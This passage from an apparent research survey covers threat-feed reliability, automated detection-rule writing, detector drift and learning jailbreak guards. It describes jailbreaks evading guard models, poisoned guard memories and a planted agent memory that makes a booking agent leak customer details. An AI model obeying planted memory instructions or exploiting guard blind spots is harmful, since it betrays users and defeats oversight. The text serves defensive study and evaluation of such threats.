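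Expensive feeds have similar gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading commercial providers in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 attack groups that both providers claimed to track, their entries overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When both listed the same item, one listed it about a month after the other.

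The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. Most judged the feeds informally, and they worried more about wasting analysts' time than about missed attacks. But one bank tested four providers by asking them about an attack group that it was observing itself. One provider knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right.

More recent work suggests that slow sharing remains a problem. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, submitted harmless but suspicious-looking programs to security vendors and tracked the marked network addresses inside them. SC Media reports that 67% of the 30 vendors ran the programs in a sandbox, but only 17% shared what they found. Some vendors delayed sharing by hours or days. Less formal sources can be faster. *TIBlender* (2026), a system that collects threat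 data from social media, picked up eight software flaws before the US government added them to its list of actively exploited flaws.

### Agreement that comes from copying

Agreement among several sources is strong evidence only if each one reached its conclusion independently. Suppose three sources each have a 1% chance of wrongly listing a particular harmless file. The chance that all three list it is one in a million if they work independently, but one in a hundred if two of them copy the third.

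In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky showed that one vendor's false detections can spread to others. It created 20 harmless programs, added fake detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products and shows the results. Within ten days, as many as 14 other vendors were detecting files that Kaspersky had falsely labelled, according to ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010). ESET, a competitor that had not followed the fake detections, noted that several of those vendors flagged only one or two of the files.

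Copying was easy because antivirus companies licensed each other's detection engines, exchanged malware samples and sent files to VirusTotal, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that it wanted to draw attention to vendors that blocked files without examining their behavior. Another competitor said in Panda Security's *Automated False Positives* that Kaspersky's own product was also susceptible to the problem. Kaspersky also said that in 2012 an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused a series of false positives.

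Copying between feeds is hard to detect from the data alone. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses in a small feed of password-guessing attackers also appeared in a much larger feed. The larger feed listed 88% of the shared addresses first, so it probably did not copy those from the small one. But the small feed could have copied the larger one, or both could have detected the same attackers independently.

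The number of copies of a rule in circulation is also weak evidence of its quality. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) counted 8.4 million occurrences of rules in 1,853 public collections, and the vast majority were duplicates. A subscriber who wants independent confirmation has to ask each source what it observed itself.

### Invented threat reports

Language models make it easier for attackers to plant false information. *The Context Flywheel* (2026) cites a study in which researchers used them to generate fake threat reports. An attacker could publish a convincing report that falsely identifies a popular program's update server as a malware control server. If several blogs repeated the claim, an automated rule writer might treat them as independent sources and block the program's updates.

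Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a system called RuleForge to write rules for detecting attacks on websites. In one experiment, it often failed to write usable rules from text alone. In *RuleForge*, Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026) gave it ten descriptions of real software flaws, most of them from a US government database. It wrote rules for eight, and human evaluators considered only four of those usable. The system can decline to write a rule when a description leaves out too much, as it did when the researchers gave it deliberately incomplete text, but a fake report can include every detail it needs.

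Asking for testable evidence is a better defence. A report about malware should come with a sample that an analyst can run to see which servers it contacts. A report about a software flaw should include a request that triggers the flaw in the real program. This would expose a wholly invented report, but an attacker can also write real malware that contacts a legitimate server. Li and colleagues mention Google's public address-lookup service at 8.8.8.8, which both malware and ordinary programs use. A report that malware contacts 8.8.8.8 could be true, but a rule blocking that address would still do widespread harm.

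### A sequence of checks

No single check would catch all these errors, so an operator needs several, with the cheapest first.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Rules that the filter cannot read | Valid rules that are wrong, and faults in the checker |
| Named evidence | Claims that nobody can reproduce | Real evidence that leads to too broad a rule |
| Known harmless items | Rules that match common files or sites | Harmless items missing from the collection |
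| Backtest | Rules that match a lot of past traffic | New or rare kinds of traffic |
| Alert-only mode | False alarms in current traffic | Crashes, and attacks that get through meanwhile |
| Staged release | Faults that appear on the first machines | Faults that need an unusual machine or a later date |
| Automatic halt | Sudden crashes or floods of alarms | Missed attacks, which produce no signal |
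| Reversion | Continuing harm from a known bad update | Damage already done, and machines that cannot restart |
| Expiry | Old entries that nobody has removed | Harm before the expiry date |

A collection of harmless items can never be complete. AV-Comparatives (2011), which tests antivirus products, points out that "[n]obody has all legitimate files that exist". A backtest on the organisation's own traffic helps by including the programs its staff use, but a short stored record can miss programs that rarely run. A program that runs once every 90 days has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a 30-day record.

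Backtests can also reject good rules. If a new rule matches something in last month's traffic, the match may be a false alarm or an attack that nobody noticed, so someone has to check. SESG's release rule and the spam defence Reject On Negative Impact avoid this problem by testing on examples with known labels, but such collections are smaller and less varied than real traffic.

Alert-only mode would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash. The update of 19 July was meant to gather data about possible new attack techniques, but it crashed machines as soon as the sensor tried to apply it. Alert-only mode protects against wrong decisions by the filter, but only a test on real machines can show whether the filter keeps running.

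The size of the first release group determines which faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault affects a share *q* of machines at random, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* machines is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a group of 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of including an affected one, and a group of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. The CrowdStrike fault affected nearly every Windows machine that received the file and had a recent sensor, so even a tiny group would have revealed it. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

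The group must also resemble the other machines. A test on office laptops, however many, may reveal nothing about hospital equipment. Each stage takes time, during which the remaining machines lack the new protection, so operators sometimes shorten the process in an emergency, as Cloudflare did with one of its React2Shell rules.

An automatic halt depends on monitoring the right signals. A crashed machine may send no error report, so the system has to treat a sudden loss of contact as a sign of trouble. CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The system would miss a fault that disconnected one machine in 1,000 unless it compared the updated machines with similar ones that had not received the update. A rule that wrongly allows an attack is even harder to detect, because it produces fewer alarms and may look like an improvement.

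Reverting an update remotely works only if the machine can still receive instructions. As a safeguard, each machine can keep its last working update and return to it automatically after a failed start, without waiting for the network. But reverting cannot recover a sale or an urgent message that the filter already blocked.

Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten mistake can last, but feeds keep entries for different lengths of time. Li and colleagues found one feed that kept addresses for 90 days, another that kept them for 30, and a third that retained over 99% of its entries throughout the study. In three malware feeds, more than 40% of the entries had been there two years earlier. Some of those servers may still have been dangerous, so a short expiry date can remove useful protection along with stale entries. The operator can renew an entry when there is fresh evidence for it and let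 the others lapse.

### Turning advisories into rules within minutes

Several companies now automate much of this sequence. Mars Security claims its product turns a newly published advisory into a working rule within minutes, according to SC Media's *Mars Security launches real-time threat intelligence to detection platform* (2026). The product tests each rule against 30 days of the customer's past data, then passes it on for review and deployment. Mitiga's *Turning an Attacker's Toolkit on Our Own Detections* describes a group of AI agents that draft rules, look for faults in them and test them on customer data, with people still involved. Both descriptions come from the vendors themselves, and neither shows how many bad rules get through.

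AWS has published more detail about RuleForge, though it too is reporting on its own system. For each software flaw, RuleForge writes five candidate rules and can revise each one up to five times. A candidate then faces five checks:

1. A language model invents seven malicious requests and three harmless ones, and the rule must classify at least eight of the ten correctly.
2. A second use of a language model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or to match something other than the flaw.
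3. The rule runs over a sample of up to five billion records of real web traffic per month and must match between 10 and 500 internet addresses.
4. More than 70% of those addresses must already have a bad reputation.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

The first check is lenient because the model sometimes labels its own examples wrongly. A rule can pass even if it flags two of the three harmless requests. In a comparison on 50 flaws, RuleForge accepted 67% fewer bad rules with the second check and lost no good ones. Garg and colleagues found that the model judged better when asked to look for specific faults than when asked whether a rule was correct.

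The traffic checks also have limits. A rule for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited would match no hostile traffic, so it could not meet the minimum of ten addresses. A rule that matches 500 addresses can pass even if nearly 150 of them have no bad reputation. Some of the reputation data comes from outside threat feeds, which may be late, wrong or copied. AWS applies these checks only to rules that do not examine the request body, so other rules depend more on the language model and the human reviewer.

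### What human reviewers catch

Reviewers find errors that automated checks miss. Garg and colleagues compared the language model's comments on nine rules with those of human experts. The comments broadly agreed on six rules, but on the other three the model's were too confident and omitted limitations that the experts noticed. Gen Digital's reviewer also rejected three rules that had passed the Agent Threat Rules project's own tests.

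These reviewers examined small batches, and they may become less attentive as the number of rules grows. In 2025 a US government database published more than 15 times as many serious flaws as one AWS team could write rules for by hand. AWS limits how many flaws RuleForge handles to avoid overwhelming the reviewers. One bank analyst told Bouwman and colleagues that the bank tended to ignore emails from a source that sent so many, while a source that wrote twice a year got its attention.

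None of these studies measures how often reviewers approve a bad rule. An operator could measure this by adding rules with known faults to the review queue and counting how many are approved. Garg and colleagues report a 336% productivity advantage for RuleForge over manual rule writing, but not what share of its rules the reviewers rejected. *Autonomous Detection Engineering* (Bulut and Mangal, 2025), from Microsoft, also proposes gradual automation with people involved, to relieve analysts of repetitive work.

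Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the update contains. Someone reading CrowdStrike's file on 19 July would have seen a reasonable pattern in a field that the template's definition allowed. The mistake was in the sensor's code, which had been on customers' machines since February.

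## How learned rules drift without an attacker

Updates can pass every check in the previous section and still make a filter worse over time, even if nobody is attacking the learning process. This rule drift is easy to confuse with threat shift because both lead to more mistakes. Learning is the remedy for threat shift but can make rule drift worse.

### How quickly unchanged detectors lose accuracy

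Malware researchers call threat shift "concept drift". Early tests often mixed old and new programs at random, which hid the drift because a detector could train on malware from the same period as its test programs, or later. *TESSERACT* (2018) retested two published detectors of Android malware. Their F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83 with the years mixed, but fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

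*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) followed the decline for longer, using more than a million Android apps. A detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 had an F1 of 97.5 out of 100 on other apps from those years. Its average F1 fell to 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and to 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with large differences from year to year. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% to 64.1%, but its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

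The decline can be much slower. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of EMBER, a Windows malware detector, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and late 2024. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a language-model-based detector that kept its detection rate for nine months without retraining. But the malware was older than the language model, so the model's training data may have included the samples or reports about them.

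Jailbreaks also change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests covering ten months of 2023. A guard model trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The collection includes only reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not adapting to the guard.

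Sometimes only a detector's threshold becomes inaccurate. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, describes a malware detector whose threshold was meant to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. In two months of the test, the actual rates were 0.35% and 0.62%, although the detector ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. On a million harmless files, those rates would mean 3,500 and 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000.

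A threshold can fail even when the traffic stays the same. Some guards read the internal activity of a language model, and a supplier may replace that model without warning. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts may then flag more than twice as many, or fewer than half. Setting a new threshold recovers most of the lost accuracy if all the scores have moved together, but helps much less if the scores of attacks and harmless prompts have moved closer to each other.

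Operators usually respond to threat shift by having experts regularly label new samples and retraining the detector on them. According to *Trident* (2026), this works but is slow and expensive. True labels also tend to arrive late, so *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) considers alarms based on the error rate of limited use for malware. Operators therefore have good reasons to let a filter learn from fewer labels, or from the evidence its own decisions produce, but doing so makes rule drift more likely.

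### Lessons that are too broad

A few cases are rarely enough to determine how broad a rule should be. Suppose a company receives three malicious invoices in a week, all compressed files from new senders. A rule that blocks compressed files from new senders would catch all three, but it would also block every new supplier who compresses an invoice.

More cases don't help if they are too similar. Canale trained MalConv, a detector that reads the raw bytes of a file, on a large collection of Windows programs. It flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with programming tools represented in its training data. When Canale left one family of tools out of the training data, the detector flagged 29.9% of the harmless files built with those tools. It had learned to recognise the tools instead of the malware. A detector that used facts about each file's structure did much better.

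### Forgetting old threats

A model stores everything it learns in the same set of weights. If it trains only on this month's attacks, it can get worse at recognizing last year's, and nothing in the new data will correct that. Haque and colleagues cite earlier research that found this problem in malware detectors and reduced it by mixing old examples into the new training data. *LFreeDA* (2025) periodically trains a new model from scratch on both old and new samples.

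Forgetting is not inevitable. AdaptiveGuard kept its score on plain-language prompts when Yang and colleagues taught it new jailbreaks.

A list of written rules loses an old protection only when a person or program deletes or rewrites a rule. This makes the loss easier to trace, but keeping every rule creates a different problem.

### Many accurate rules, one inaccurate filter

Rules that are each very accurate can make an inaccurate filter. If a filter has *n* independent rules and each one flags a share *f* of harmless items, the share that at least one rule flags is

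P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 500 rules each have a false positive rate of 0.01% and their errors are independent, together they flag about 4.9% of harmless items. On a million harmless items, one rule would raise 100 false alarms, while all 500 would flag nearly 49,000. The total would be lower if the rules tended to flag the same items.

To keep the total near 0.1%, each of the 500 rules could flag only about two harmless items in a million. To be fairly confident that a rule met this standard, an operator would have to run it over roughly 1.5 million harmless items without an alarm, and few tests of single rules are that large. The growth is also hard to stop because maintainers tend to add rules far more often than they remove them, as Katz and Livshits found for a public rule set.

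### Counting silence as success

When a filter blocks an item, no one can find out what the item would have done. Suppose a rule blocks 100 items, 60 of them wrongly, and only three of the 60 senders appeal. If the system counts every block without an appeal as correct, it calculates the rule's precision (the share of blocked items that really are attacks) as 97%, when it is actually 40%.

A cautious confidence formula would not correct the mistake. LiSA itself counts only reported cases. But if another system put 97 successes and three failures into LiSA's formula, the rule would score about 0.925, far above the threshold of 0.55, even though the true counts would give it about 0.32.

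The operator can detect the error by having someone review a random sample of the blocked items. In a sample of 20, about 12 should be harmless. If the rule had a precision of 97%, the whole batch would contain only three harmless items. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the true precision, from about 20% to 60%, but that is enough to justify suspending the rule. The sample has to be random because people who appeal may differ from those who don't.

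Random samples are much less useful for finding missed attacks. If a filter lets through 50 attacks among a million items, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including any of them.

Piet and colleagues built a tool that looks for missed jailbreaks by their effects. If a prompt produces a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with. The tool then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the answers contain several kinds of harm. The researchers tested it on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were new to their trained guard. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the tool caught 79% of one kind and 51% of the other, while the guard caught 14% and 10%. The tool was less accurate than the guard on familiar jailbreaks, so they suggest using it to find cases for analysts.

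### Filters that label their own training data

Some filters avoid the cost of human labels by training on their own decisions as if they were correct. A wrong decision then becomes a mislabeled training example, which makes further wrong decisions more likely. *ADAPT* (2025) calls this self-poisoning.

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, worked this way. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from the detector's original evaluation and found that its accuracy soon declined as it learned from its own mistakes. *MORPH* (2024) later tested an improved version and found that the updates lowered its F1 score by 2.65% compared with leaving it unchanged. Adding some human labels reduced the effect.

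Piet and colleagues had more success with jailbreaks, but only under certain conditions. The table gives the share of jailbreaks their guard caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Initial human-labelled data | Retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
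| One week | Every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |

After a month of human labels, the guard's own labels were as good as real ones, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each version of the guard could recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks. When the guard started with only one week of human labels, learning from its own labels made it worse than not updating it at all. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data also removed the benefit, even after a month of human labels.

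### Storing each attack with a harmless counterpart

Researchers at the university KAIST and the Korean bank KakaoBank published *Membrane* in June 2026 to address overly broad lessons. Their guard learns by adding entries to a memory, while its weights stay fixed. Each entry describes an attack strategy, the conditions for blocking a request, and similar requests that the guard should allow. One entry covers people who use a story or a research project as a pretext for asking about weapons. Under this entry, the guard should block requests for operational detail and allow requests for help with defensive safety plans.

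Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. After the guard judges both, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete a memory entry, or do nothing. The system then writes any new text. Ordinary code rejects entries that are badly formed or duplicated, or that would exceed the memory's capacity. When a new request arrives, the system looks up similar entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to make its decision.

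The researchers tested Membrane on AgentHarm with six kinds of jailbreak, using 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks for each. The ranges below cover all six.

| Guard | How it learns | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Paired memory | 7–14% | 1–53% |
| AGrail | Memory of safety checks | 28–32% | 27–56% |
| GuardAgent | Memory of past cases | 52–53% | 9–36% |
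| ShieldAgent | Does not learn | 52–54% | 11–35% |
| TrustAgent | Does not learn | 73–85% | 0–15% |

Membrane had the best balance between allowing harmful tasks and refusing harmless ones on every kind of jailbreak, but it still allowed 43% to 53% of harmful tasks for the three hardest kinds. The harmless counterparts helped it avoid unnecessary refusals. On average over the six jailbreaks and the original tasks, Membrane refused 6.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 20.5% without the paired blocking and allowing conditions and 26.2% without learning from pairs.

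Most of these tests used a memory that had stopped changing. When the memory kept learning from a kind of attack that was new to it, refusals of harmless requests rose in 11 of 12 trials. In the most extreme trial, the share of attacks that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Pairing therefore reduces overgeneralising but does not stop it. The trials also supplied a harmless counterpart for every attack, which live traffic would not.

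In the poisoning test, the researchers planted false entries equal to 10% or 20% of the memory. An attacker who could only give false feedback raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10.8% to 15.4% at the 20% level. One who could write entries directly raised it to 32.1%. Neither got more than 2.5% of harmful requests through, compared with 2.1% before the attack. Giving unreviewed entries a tenth of the normal weight in lookups kept all the planted ones from reaching the guard. This would probably also delay genuine new lessons until someone had reviewed them. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knew the guard's instructions.

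### Tracing a change to one memory

When an agent with a large memory starts to behave differently, its operator has to work out which memory is responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for this. In its example, an agent booking a flight looks up five memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. Only changing the one with the address stops the agent from leaking the customer's details.

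Like ExpGuard, DriftGuard prepares by comparing paired runs. One run uses all the agent's memories, and the other removes the suspected bad instruction from a single memory but keeps its useful facts. The comparison answers four questions:

1. Did the agent's next action change?
2. Did a successful attack stop working?
3. Did a breach of policy disappear?
4. Did a failed task succeed?

The system does this three times for each memory and takes the majority answer to each question. In live use, a 7-billion-parameter model predicts the four answers instead, and a language model rewrites any memory that looks too risky.

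The researchers tried three attacks on three sets of tasks. DriftGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 20% and 77% to between 3% and 6%. It also helped the agents complete more tasks in every combination of attack and task set, but added about 1.5 seconds per task.

Finding the responsible memory was harder. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard found between 48% and 73% of the harmful ones. In one set of tests, only about 4% of memories were harmful, so roughly four in five memories flagged at that setting would have been harmless. These false alarms matter less if the system only rewrites flagged memories than if it deletes them.

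DriftGuard changes one memory at a time, so it can miss harm that several memories cause together. If an agent has stored the same bad lesson twice, altering only one copy may change nothing, so both copies will appear harmless. Pan and colleagues also tested DriftGuard on memories that attackers had planted, not on lessons that became too broad through ordinary use, which may be harder to detect.

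### Remedies and their side effects

Rebuilding from a fixed base, as SESG does with its model and LiSA with its notes, keeps errors in one version from passing directly to the next. It does not correct the evidence, so a mislabelled example will affect every new version until someone removes it. Rebuilding also takes more work as the evidence accumulates.

A frozen test set can reveal forgetting because every version of the filter faces the same examples. But it contains no new attacks, and a model can do well on familiar examples without doing well in use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, which would explain part of the gap. An operator can add a second test set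 drawn from recent traffic and keep both sets out of training.

Expiry dates limit how many rules accumulate. If 400 of the 500 rules in the earlier example expired, the share of harmless items flagged would fall from 4.9% to about 1%. But a rule may have stopped firing because attackers gave up the method it blocked, and they could return to it once the rule is gone. If the operator has kept a sample of the attack, as GRIDAI does, they can easily check whether another rule still catches it before letting the old one expire.

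Audit samples are the best protection against missing outcomes, but they take up reviewers' time. Reviewing 20 blocked items for each of 500 rules would mean 10,000 reviews. Reviewers can save time by sampling from the whole filter first, then looking more closely at the rules that block the most items.

### Small steps that add up

Many limits apply to each update separately. Suppose an operator allows each weekly update to raise the false positive rate by at most 0.02 percentage points. A filter that starts at 0.1% could reach 1.14% after a year without breaking the limit. On a million harmless items, false alarms would rise from 1,000 to 11,400, an increase the operator would not have approved in a single update. A staged release would probably not reveal the problem, because it compares machines that are only one update apart.

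The release rule Ming and colleagues use for SESG has the same gap. The score on an older threat could fall from 98 to 78 over four releases that each pass, though no such decline occurred in the published rounds.

A limit on total change closes the gap by comparing every update with a fixed version that a person has approved. If the operator in the example capped the total false positive rate at 0.2%, the sixth update could exceed the cap, and someone would have to decide whether to accept it. The comparison should also count how many individual decisions have changed. If a filter stops blocking 500 harmless messages and starts blocking 500 others, its false positive rate stays the same even though different people are now blocked.

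As threats change, a filter will sometimes need to go beyond the cap. The operator can then review the whole difference from the approved version, using a fresh audit sample as part of the review, and make the new version the reference. If reviewers look only at the latest update before moving the reference, small changes can start adding up again.
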